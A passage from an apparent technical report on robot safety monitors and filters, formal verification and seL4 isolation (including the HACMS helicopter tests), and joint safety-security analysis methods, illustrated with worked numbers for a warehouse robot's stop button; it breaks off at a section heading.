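A Simplex monitor either accepts or rejects each command, whereas a safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value measures how much room the robot has left before it reaches a safety limit.

Take a robot at distance *d* from a wall, and suppose it must never come closer than *d*_min. Define

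*h* = *d* − *d*_min.

While *h* is positive the robot has room to spare, at zero it is exactly at the limit, and below zero it has broken the rule. It would be enough to forbid any movement towards the wall once *h* reaches zero, but a robot cannot stop dead. The filter therefore restricts how fast *h* may shrink, and the restriction tightens as *h* gets smaller:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

The designer chooses the positive number α. When the robot approaches the wall at speed *v*, *h* shrinks at exactly that speed, so the condition becomes

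*v* ≤ α*h*.

When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and *d*_min is 0.5 metres, *h* is 2.5 metres. But if the distance sensor's error can reach 0.3 metres, the wall may be that much closer than it appears, so the filter has to use 2.2 metres instead.

| | α = 1 per second | α = 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Highest approach speed, perfect sensor | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| Highest approach speed, 0.3 m sensor error | 2.2 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
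| Time to go from 3 m to 0.6 m from the wall, perfect sensor | 3.2 s | 6.4 s |

The last row assumes that the robot always drives as fast as the rule allows. Its remaining room then falls exponentially, as 2.5 × e^(−α*t*), so it keeps slowing down and never quite reaches the limit. The lower α is more cautious and adds 3.2 seconds to each approach. A robot that drives up to a shelf 1,000 times a day would spend nearly an hour longer doing so.

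The filter itself solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If *u*_des is the command from the main controller, it picks the command *u* that makes

‖*u* − *u*_des‖²

as small as possible while obeying the rule. Suppose the main controller commands 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. With α = 1 and a perfect sensor, the filter cuts the first figure to 2.5 and leaves the second alone. The robot carries on with its task, a little more slowly.

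This works even when nobody knows what the main controller will do. The Robotarium is a laboratory where small wheeled robots drive on a floor of about 12 by 14 feet, and people anywhere can upload code to control them. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking every program in advance would be hopeless, so the laboratory treats the code as a black box and uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions.

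The wall example has a weakness, which is that it treats speed as something the robot can change at will. To follow the rule exactly, the robot has to slow down at a rate of α²*h*. With α = 1 and 2.5 metres of room, that is 2.5 metres per second squared, and the warehouse robot's brakes manage only 2. With α = 0.5 it is about 0.6, which is easy. A better function for a machine with limited brakes subtracts the braking distance as well:

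*h* = *d* − *d*_min − *v*²/(2*a*).

Hobbs and colleagues use a function of this kind for a car approaching a wall. The filter then uses the same physics as the Simplex switching distance, but it still needs a separate allowance for the half-second delay.

Engineers disagree about how smoothly filters intervene. Hobbs and colleagues present smooth intervention as the main advantage of filters over switching, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering among the drawbacks of filters and prefers Simplex for robots with little computing power. A filter also has to finish its optimisation within every control step, while a simple switch has less to calculate.

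### How much interference will people accept?

The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system can prevent collisions only if pilots leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

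In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an intervention after that point will not annoy anyone. Pilots can also select a mode for flying low, which has smaller margins and gives them less protection.

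The margin therefore depends on what users will tolerate as well as on physics. An F-16 pilot has a strong personal interest in a large enough margin. But a robot fleet manager who raises α to save that hour a day benefits, while the people walking past the shelves bear most of the risk.

### What Safe-ROS proved

Proving a monitor correct is easier than proving a whole robot correct, but it still leaves much unproven. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives an unusually candid account of these gaps. The study used an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot, for an inspection task modelled on a British nuclear site. The robot's ordinary navigation software ran on ROS, a widely used set of programs for connecting a robot's components. The researchers added a small safety program alongside this software, and its only rule was to stop the robot when an obstacle was within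 5 cm.

They verified two things. The first was the safety program's decision. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to establish

G(too_close → F stopped).

In words, whenever the program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped, where a "belief" is a fact stored in the program's memory. They also verified the override, the code between the navigation software and the motors. Using the verification language Dafny, they proved that the override sends a speed of zero whenever the safety program has requested a stop, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof covers a model of the override's logic, not the Python version that runs on the robot.

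They then tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while the robot was driving. In the laboratory, it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In the simulation, the safety program intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from walls.

The biggest gap in the proof is the word "eventually". The model checker could not handle explicit times, so the proof would hold equally for a robot that took a minute to stop. The proof also doesn't show that 5 cm is enough. With the warehouse robot's brakes and delay, the switching formula implies that 5 cm is enough only at very low speeds, up to about 0.1 metres per second. A robot with a much shorter delay could go faster, but somebody would have to measure and guarantee that delay.

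Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that their verification does not cover mistakes in perception, late messages or motors that respond imperfectly. The safety program shares its lidar, computer and some software with the navigation system it checks, although they intend to separate the two in a final version. They point out that stopping beside a hazard may not be safe, and that they have not proved the whole system safe. They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the present rule. Their method would be more useful for a rule that a cut-off cannot enforce, such as driving back to the door, but that remains future work.

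### Where the guarantees run out

A monitor cannot choose a safe command if none exists. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres in front of the warehouse robot as it drives at 4 metres per second. The robot needs 6 metres to stop, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the person at about 3.5 metres per second. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, and the designers need a separate rule for that case, such as braking at full force. To prevent the collision, the robot has to pass every shelf that could hide someone at no more than 2.6 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can stop within 3 metres.

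Two limits can also conflict, as when a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical problem first, as a human pilot would, and may let the drone leave the area while it avoids the ground. A single system that considers both limits can often find a manoeuvre that satisfies them, but it takes more time and money to develop.

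The guarantee also depends on accurate numbers. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes manage 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, the robot needs 10 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 6 metres will let it hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second, even though the software has worked exactly as proved. Designers can protect against this by assuming the worst braking they consider possible, but the robot then starts to brake at 10 metres on dry floors too. In *Not an Accident*, a study of humanoids, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded that the guarantees of safety filters hold only if their settings suit the task and the surroundings, and that no general method exists for finding such settings.

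The monitor can also fail if it shares sensors with the navigation software. A lidar beam can pass through a glass door, so if both rely on the same lidar, both can miss the door and the robot can drive into it even though its safety filter is working correctly. An attacker who feeds false readings to that lidar also corrupts the input to both. A second kind of sensor, such as ultrasound, would detect the glass, but the monitor would need extra code to combine the two sensors' readings. Each such addition makes the monitor less simple and therefore harder to trust.

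### Keeping attackers away from the monitor

A monitor designed without any assumptions about the complex controller should also work when an attacker has taken over that controller. It can serve both safety and security, like the simple speed limiter on a robot arm, provided that the attacker cannot access the monitor.

In many designs, an intruder can disable or bypass the trusted controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the backup, the protection is lost. An intruder who controls the operating system can cause the same failure on purpose, or leave the monitor running and send commands to the motors by another route. This is a practical concern, since flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid made its collision detection accessible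 to attackers.

The most thorough protection is a separate computer with its own sensors and its own switch on the motors, but the extra weight and power may be too much for a small drone. The alternative is to use a separation kernel to divide one computer into compartments that cannot interfere with each other. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory and hardware. A separation kernel allows programs to communicate only through channels the designers have defined.

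The best-known kernel for this purpose is seL4, which is small and general enough to enforce many different arrangements. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that it has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no program can gain more authority than the designers gave it, or read or change data without permission. An ordinary Linux system, which has undiscovered flaws, can run in one compartment while the monitor runs in another, so an attacker who breaks into Linux controls only Linux.

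### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this idea in a programme called HACMS, mainly on a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter could not be hacked.

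The defenders rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, techniques for proving mathematically how software behaves. They also divided its mission computer into compartments. Engineers then applied the same approach to the helicopter in stages. They first moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split it into several compartments with narrow channels between them. Finally, they replaced the most critical parts with more trustworthy code and left the camera software in its own Linux compartment. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, which matters because few companies employ specialists in formal proof.

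The hackers had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The defenders then gave them all the code and documentation and full control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken in, but they still could not get out of it. In February 2017, DARPA repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it handled. On 6 August 2021, hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to defeat the quadcopter, as Gernot (2021) reported on seL4's own mailing list.

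This is strong evidence about one kind of attack, because the hackers had far more help than a real attacker could expect, and the same kind of team had succeeded easily before. DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment fairly describes the kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more careful about the whole aircraft. It says that the link between the kernel's proofs and the security of the complete system was still informal, and that the analysis of the quadcopter left out simple radio jamming. The proofs also exclude timing channels, in which a program learns secrets from how long operations take.

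### Newer designs

HACMS made sure that commands to the aircraft were genuine, but a genuine command can still be harmful. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, consider an attacker who controls the ground station, perhaps a disgruntled employee, and has also broken into the drone's network software. Their design puts the network software in one seL4 compartment and the flight control software in another, along with a monitor that checks every command against safety rules. Isolation alone would not stop the harmful commands, because they arrive through the proper channel, and without isolation an attacker who controlled the drone's operating system could route commands around the monitor. They built the design for two widely used autopilots but ran it only in a simulated drone, so it has not yet been tested the way HACMS was.

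*Ringmaster* (2026) reports a test on a real quadcopter that used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to plan its route. The system relies on a protected area built into the processor instead of a separation kernel. Without this protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone, and stopping the route planner mid-mission made the drone fail its test. With the protection, the researchers could not make the drone hit the obstacle, even when they crashed Linux entirely. After such a crash, the drone may not complete its mission, but it keeps the function that prevents a collision.

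Isolation in time is less mature than isolation in memory. If a monitor gets processor time a quarter of a second late, a robot moving at 4 metres per second travels another metre in the meantime. A version of seL4 is designed to guarantee each program its share of processor time, but researchers had not finished verifying it when *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) appeared. The same paper calls seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" because it leaves even basic tasks such as managing memory to the developer. It reports that several projects to build products on the kernel were apparently abandoned after a few years.

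That seems to conflict with the claim in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that such systems can cost less than traditional testing. Both may be true, since the HACMS engineers had help from the kernel's developers. DARPA has since started a programme called PROVERS to make the tools usable without such help. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, describes the programme's intended users as defence and aerospace engineers who are not experts in formal methods. In an early result from the programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for a multi-drone surveillance mission, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The drones were simulated, but the test included real hardware.

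The US Air Force also plans to use such tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The Reaper work is one of a group of projects that will each last about two years. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* lists what the projects are meant to measure, including the cost, time and expertise the methods require. Until those results are public, a maker of delivery robots has little basis for estimating what a well-isolated monitor would cost.

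Isolation also makes the monitor harder to adjust. A robot that moves from a dry warehouse to a wet loading bay needs different settings, so someone must be able to change them, and an attacker may be able to use the same access. One compromise is to let on-site staff tighten the limits at any time, but require an update signed by the manufacturer to loosen them. An intruder who reached the settings could then slow or stop the robots, but could not make them drive faster than the manufacturer allows.

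## Which methods analyse safety and security together?

Safety and security teams often miss conflicts between their requirements because they analyse the robot separately. For example, attackers could use the same access that lets staff change a robot's limits. Once somebody notices this, an easy compromise is to let staff tighten the limits but not loosen them.

Car makers, for example, analyse safety and security separately. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers ask how each function might fail. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. Under the security standard ISO/SAE 21434, other engineers ask what an attacker could do and how. The division made sense when vehicles had no network connections and attackers had to reach them in person. It also reflects a difference in evidence, since tests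 can establish how often a brake fails but not how often somebody will attack it.

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) describes a cross-check between the safety and security analyses. The security team compares the outcomes of attacks that look dangerous with the safety team's list of hazards. When an outcome matches a listed hazard, the security team can reuse the driving situations the safety team has already worked out. Other outcomes match no hazard because the safety team considered only faults. For example, a fault might make one car brake for no reason, but few faults would make every car in a city brake at a time an attacker chose.

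This kind of cross-check finds hazards that one team has overlooked, but it is less likely to find a conflict between two sensible requirements.

### An emergency stop that checks who is asking

Suppose the warehouse robot that needs 6 metres to stop from 4 metres per second also has a wireless stop button for the staff. The safety team wants the robot to obey any stop command at once. The security team points out that anybody with a cheap radio could then halt it, and wants the robot to authenticate each command first. If the check takes 50 milliseconds, the robot travels another

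4 × 0.05 = 0.2 metres

before it reacts, so it now needs 6.2 metres.

The delay depends on the method. A small processor can usually check a tag made with a shared secret key in well under a millisecond, while checking a public-key signature may take tens of milliseconds or more. But if all the buttons share one secret key, a thief who extracts it from one button can forge commands from any of them.

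A more serious risk is that the robot rejects a genuine command. Each message carries a number that must be higher than the last one, to stop an attacker from recording a command and replaying it. If a button's count resets when somebody changes its battery, the robot treats the next press as a replay and keeps driving.

Even with authentication, anyone with a jammer can stop a robot that halts when its radio messages cease, as the humanoid in the Siemens trials did.

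The robot can avoid most of the delay by signalling the brakes before it checks the stop command. Its brakes take half a second to engage, so it could cancel a forged stop before losing any speed. This works only while the robot can check commands as fast as they arrive. If an attacker floods it with forged commands, it may have to either brake for them or ignore real commands from staff.

### Hazard analysis with security guidewords

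Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or Hazop, to find out what could go wrong in a plant. A team takes each flow in turn and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" to it. In a robot, the flows are data. McDermid's *Safety, Security and Autonomy* traces the software versions to the early 2000s and notes that later extensions added attacks as causes. For the stop command, part of the team's table might look like this.

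| Guideword | What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The command does not arrive | Flat battery in the button | Jamming |
| Late | The robot travels too far before it reacts | Slow authentication | A flood of forged commands that the robot has to check |
| Unintended | The robot stops although nobody pressed the button | Faulty switch | A forged or replayed command |
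| Wrong | A different robot stops | Two robots with the same address | Somebody changes the address in the message |

The safety and security specialists fill in the table together, which gives them a chance to see that slow authentication can cause a late stop.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes how engineers from the British consultancy Adelard analysed safety and security together for an experimental self-driving vehicle. They assumed an expert attacker, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. They found that false data about the target speed could make the vehicle crash into obstacles that its lidar had already detected, or brake suddenly in the middle of a junction. They also treated too many emergency stops as a hazard. One of their recommendations was for the vehicle to check that its camera feed is live and the picture is good enough.

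A Hazop lists what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely each problem is. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applied the method to part of a hydroelectric plant and found this limitation. It concluded that decisions about a limited security budget would also need numerical estimates.

### STPA and its security extensions

A team that looks for deviations may also overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a weakness of most older methods. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that Hazop and fault trees rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure to control the system properly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework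 for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the four steps of STPA, which could go as follows for the warehouse robot.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injured worker or a missed delivery, and the hazards that lead to them. One hazard is that the robot moves while somebody is in its path. Another is that it stands in front of a fire exit.
2. It draws the control structure. A worker presses the button, the robot's controller receives the command and applies the brakes, and a lamp on the robot shows the worker whether it has stopped.
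3. It looks for unsafe control actions. A worker may fail to give a stop that is needed, or give one that leaves the robot blocking the exit. The stop may come too late, or it may end too soon, while somebody is still reaching under the robot.
4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about, and how the robot might fail to carry out a correct command.

The rejected stop appears in the fourth step. The worker presses the button in time and the radio delivers the message, but the authentication software rejects it, as specified, because the message number is too low. A search for broken parts would miss this problem because every part is working.

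STPA-Sec, which Leveson developed with William Young, keeps the early steps and adds deliberate causes to the last one. For example, an attacker might switch the lamp to "stopped" while the robot is still moving, so that the worker sees no reason to press the button. Because the analysis starts from losses, the team does not have to guess every attacker's plans first. But the method leads mainly to attacks that make the robot unsafe, which *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) lists as a limitation. If the robot stores its video of the warehouse unencrypted, a thief can copy the video without affecting how the robot drives, and the analysis may miss this risk.

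STPA-SafeSec, a 2017 extension, gives security more weight. Besides drawing the diagram of who controls what, the team maps the physical devices and networks that carry the commands, and checks each one for threats to integrity and availability. For the warehouse robot, this map would show whether the stop button uses the same radio channel as the robot's video. If it does, anyone who can overload the video link can also delay a stop. Kolb and colleagues note that such an analysis can reveal conflicts between safety and security, but that experts must still do it manually and it provides no way to document the conflicts.

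### Computing an attack–fault tree

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree does the same with an attacker's goal and the steps towards it. An attack–fault tree contains both. With invented probabilities, a tree for the warehouse robot might say that it fails to stop when a worker presses the button if any of these happens:

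- the equipment is faulty (3 in 10,000 presses);
- the robot rejects the genuine command (5 in 10,000);
- somebody is jamming the radio at that moment (1 in 1,000) *and* the robot does not notice that it has lost the link (1 in 10), perhaps because some other messages still get through.

The jamming branch needs both of its conditions, so its probability is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Any one branch is enough for the accident. If the branches are independent, the chance of a failed stop is therefore

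1 − (1 − 0.0003) × (1 − 0.0005) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 9 in 10,000. Without authentication, the robot cannot reject a genuine command in this way and the figure falls to 4 in 10,000.

A separate tree covers attackers who want to halt the robot. Suppose someone tries a forged command in 5% of shifts and a jammer in 1%, and both always work on a robot without authentication. The chance of a malicious stop is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6% per shift. With authentication, a forger also needs the secret key. If 2% of forgers have it, forged commands succeed in 0.1% of shifts.

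| | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to stop when a worker presses the button | 4 in 10,000 presses | 9 in 10,000 presses |
| A stranger halts the robot | 6% of shifts | 1.1% of shifts |

The trees make the conflict visible, but the second row is correct only if people who can no longer forge a command give up, which is probably too optimistic. If half of them bought jammers instead, strangers would halt the robot in about 3.6% of shifts. Fault trees never needed to allow for this kind of switch, because repairing a radio does not make a worn brake more likely to fail in another way.

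Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, of which seven combine fault trees with attack trees. Only five of the 14 could express all four relations between safety and security measures, including antagonism. None introduced a new element for the interaction or a new measure of how much one property reduces the other. The published examples were mostly small, and they found no large case study.

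### SAFT-GT: recalculating the risk while a quadcopter runs

A tree drawn during design goes out of date when somebody installs new software or discovers a new flaw. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) describe SAFT-GT, a set of tools that rebuilds the tree while the system is running. Their test case was a quadcopter that follows a route sent by a control computer over Wi-Fi.

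The tools record which programs are running, which of them exchange data, and which software libraries each one uses. They search public databases for known flaws in those libraries and turn the results into attack trees. Safety experts have already drawn fault trees by hand for accidents such as the drone flying into a person, and have marked the events that an attacker could also cause. The tools attach the attack trees to those events. A program called a model checker then calculates the mean time to failure, which is how long the drone would run on average before the accident happened. The drone's planning software can use this figure to decide, for example, to abandon the mission and fly back.

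The attack probabilities come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public estimate of how likely attackers are to use a given flaw. The tools assume that the score is the chance of an attack within 30 days and that the rate of attacks, λ, stays constant:

λ = −ln(1 − score) / 30 days.

For a score of 5%, λ is about 0.0017 per day, so the average wait for an attack is 1/λ, or about 585 days. If the score rises to 20%, the wait falls to about 134 days. Scores can fall as well as rise, for instance after a patch comes out, and Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that their constant rate does not capture this.

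In the laboratory, the tools found 265 software dependencies and 77 known flaws relevant to the accidents in the fault trees. The largest combined tree had 1,845 nodes, too many to draw by hand. A full run took about 860 seconds, mostly to search the databases and list the dependencies. Rebuilding and calculating the largest tree took only about 25 seconds. Many small quadcopters can fly for only about half an hour, so a full run could take about half the flight. However, a full run is necessary only when the software or the list of known flaws changes.

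The rest of the evaluation was a two-hour workshop with seven researchers, who knew more about safety than about security. Six of them rated the approach relevant or very relevant. One said it was applicable overall, and six were neutral. They saw presentations but did not use the tools. Neither the workshop nor the timings show whether a drone with SAFT-GT makes better decisions than one without it.

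SAFT-GT considers only published flaws, unless an expert adds others by hand. It does not cover attacks on the mechanism that reconfigures the drone, although one of the workshop experts pointed out that this mechanism gives attackers new opportunities. Pekaric and colleagues advise against reading the mean time to failure as a real prediction, and use it only to compare configurations. Even these comparisons need care, because they state at one point that a falling value means a more secure state, when a shorter time to failure means a less secure one.

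SAFT-GT does not model countermeasures, which is its most important omission for analysing conflicts between safety and security. It detects that a patched library no longer has a known flaw. But if the patch also makes the drone respond more slowly to a stop command, the tree stays the same and the drone appears to have become safer with no drawback.

### Comparing the methods on the same machine

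The *STPA Handbook* states that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. However, Sulaman (2017) reports that STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gave similar results for a car collision avoidance system. FMEA is an older method that lists how each component can fail and what would follow. Sulaman's comparison covered only safety.

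In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) tried three methods for analysing safety and security together on the Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous cargo ship. FMVEA extends FMEA to include attacks. With CHASSIS, analysts start from the ways people use a system and work out how each could go wrong or invite misuse. The hours in the table are sums of the times the researchers recorded for each activity.

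| Method | Hours | Mostly found | Tended to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55 | Failures of single components and attacks on them, such as jamming of the wireless link | Interactions between components, and between safety and security |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | Trouble from the order of operations, such as an operator who gives commands before finishing the safety checks | Depends on which experts take part, so another team may get different results |
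| STPA with STPA-Sec | 105 | Unsafe interactions, such as setting a route when the dock has not given permission | Information leaks that do not affect how the boat is controlled |

STPA thus took nearly twice as long as FMVEA. The times are only a rough guide, because the three methods start from different information and the team used them one after another on the same boat, so it had already analysed the boat twice when it reached CHASSIS. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (2021) avoided this repetition by having two independent teams each apply one method to the same concept for an autonomous ship. It recommended combining the two methods. Torkildson and colleagues also favour combinations, such as using STPA or CHASSIS to find the hazards and FMVEA to rank them.

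We can't tell from these studies what share of the real hazards a method finds, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. The boat was also still under remote control. Torkildson and colleagues expect all three methods to be insufficient for a machine that learns, and want it checked continuously while it learns. McDermid adds that learned software may leave a robot with fewer independent defences, because it is hard to train two object-recognition programs that differ enough to fail separately.

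Some researchers doubt that safety and security analyses should be merged. Torkildson and colleagues quote a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, who feared that a unified approach might "hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve". If one mixed team writes a single requirement that the robot "shall stop on an authorised command", later readers would not know that the word "authorised" adds 0.2 metres. Keeping two separate lists of requirements and formally comparing them would record the disagreement. That seems better than a full merger, provided that somebody is responsible for the comparison and has the authority to call both teams back.

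### Urgent patches and certified software

A conflict between safety and security can return after the teams have settled it. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the software that authenticates the robot's stop commands. The security team wants to install a fix the same day, because attackers can read the announcement too. But the safety approval covers only the version the assessor examined. Before installing the fix, the maker has to work out which functions it could affect, repeat the relevant tests and perhaps go back to the assessor.

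If a security fix takes three days to write and six weeks to approve, the owner must spend those six weeks running the robot with a flaw that attackers know about, running unapproved software, or leaving the robot idle. The safety team's caution is still reasonable, because a patch that lengthened the authentication check from 50 to 150 milliseconds would add 0.4 metres to the stopping distance, and the robot would otherwise seem to work normally.

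The best-known remedy in industrial safety networks is the "black channel". A small certified program at each end checks the sequence number, checksum and arrival time of every message, and treats everything in between as unreliable. The maker can then patch the radio software without touching the certified part. However, an ordinary checksum detects only accidental corruption, because an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message. If the maker moves authentication into the certified part to prevent forgery, any flaw later found in the authentication reopens the safety approval.

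Makers can also agree in advance with the assessor which kinds of change need only a short set of tests. In 2016 the FDA, the American medical device regulator, similarly told manufacturers that routine security patches generally do not need its review beforehand. In the meantime the owner can reduce the risk in other ways, such as by slowing the robot down. Driving at 2 metres per second instead of 4 cuts its stopping distance from 6 metres to 2, which gives people more time to get out of the way if it ignores a command. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends reviewing the hazard analysis when a safety-related component changes and when new information about a vulnerability appears, which at least brings the safety and security teams together before either has acted.

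### Assurance cases as a common framework

An assurance case can bring together a Hazop table, an STPA diagram and an attack–fault tree, which do not fit together by themselves. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) cites a standard definition of an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended in a defined environment. Car and medical device makers have long used such cases for safety, and interest in using them for security is growing. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that the same principles apply whichever property the case is about, which is why a single case can cover both safety and security.

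An assurance case has three parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that a warehouse robot stops before it reaches a worker who has pressed the stop button, even if somebody tries to prevent it from stopping. The argument divides this into smaller claims: the command arrives, the robot accepts it, and the brakes work within the available distance. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as brake tests on wet and dry floors, a log of rejected commands and a report from hired hackers. The case also lists its assumptions, for example that workers never press the button when the robot is closer than 6.2 metres. A reader who knows the warehouse would see at once that this is false, and that the robot has to drive more slowly near people.

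UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, led its development. The standard requires the maker to produce a safety case and provides long lists of topics and common mistakes that the case has to address, but it does not prescribe a particular design or set of tests. It also calls for an independent assessment and requires the maker to collect data in service that would show if the safety argument was wrong.

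The University of York has published two guides to building such cases. AMLAS (2021) covers a component that uses machine learning, such as the software that recognises people in a camera image. Its six stages deal in order with the scope, the safety requirements, the training data, the learning process, the testing and the installed component. SACE (2022) covers the whole machine in its surroundings, including what it does outside the conditions its designers planned for. Both guides concentrate on safety, so their users have to add attacks to the analysis themselves.

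A security-informed safety case analyses safety and security together by examining how an attacker could make each piece of evidence untrue. Brake tests, for instance, are weak evidence if somebody can change the brake settings afterwards, so the case also needs evidence about who can change them. PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018, calls for this kind of reasoning about connected vehicles. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy expects the industry to find it challenging.

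Regulators seem receptive to assurance cases. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, in fields from nuclear power to aviation. Among other things, the participants wanted a case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, state its assumptions, and show that operators can step in and that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also wanted cybersecurity measures from the design stage onwards, although the workshop dealt mainly with safety.

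### How far can anyone trust an assurance case?

Leveson pointed out in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British accident had already shown how serious this problem can be. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

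Defenders of assurance cases reply that the method can include a search for counter-evidence. Robin Bloomfield, one of the Adelard engineers, and the computer scientist John Rushby propose that reviewers write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and that the case must answer each of them. For the stop button, a defeater might be that the robot rejects the first press after a battery change. Security teams are used to this, because hired attackers try to prove them wrong. This is a good answer in principle, but a company that pays its own reviewers may still get lenient reviews.

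Even an honest case does not show how confident its readers should be. If a claim rests on 20 independent pieces of evidence, each 99% certain to be sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real evidence is seldom independent, and nobody can measure the 99%. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found the methods could produce implausible results and advised against relying on them without further validation.

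Data from service are a partial substitute. If the case gives a rate of 5 rejections per 10,000 genuine stops and the log shows three rejections in the first 1,000 presses, the claim is probably wrong, because at that rate three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time. This check works for rejected commands, which are fairly frequent and harmless in a test, but much less well for attacks, because a year without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried yet.

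An assurance case also has no built-in threshold for acceptance. UL 4600 sets out what the maker should argue about but leaves the acceptable level of risk open. The regulators at the British workshop mentioned the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and wanted to see that the designers had considered several options. That principle is a test of whether a further reduction in risk is worth its cost, but it provides no way to weigh fewer malicious stops against more failed ones when the same measure causes both.

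Defenders of assurance cases usually reply that a person should make that decision, and that a case is useful because it records who made it and why. This is a fair defence, and it makes assurance cases the strongest candidate for a common framework, since the other methods can supply evidence for a case but have no place to record the decision. For the warehouse robot, the case would record that authentication cuts malicious stops from 6% of shifts to between 1 and 4%, but raises failed stops from 4 to 9 in 10,000 presses. Someone, usually a manager at the company that owns the robot, then has to decide whether to install authentication.

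## Can the balance be calculated?

The manager could try to calculate the balance by putting a number on each kind of loss, multiplying it by its probability, and picking the option with the lowest total. This works well when all the losses are in the same unit, such as seconds or money, but less well when one option injures more people and the other fails more often, or when an opponent can change the probabilities.

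### A break-even point for jamming

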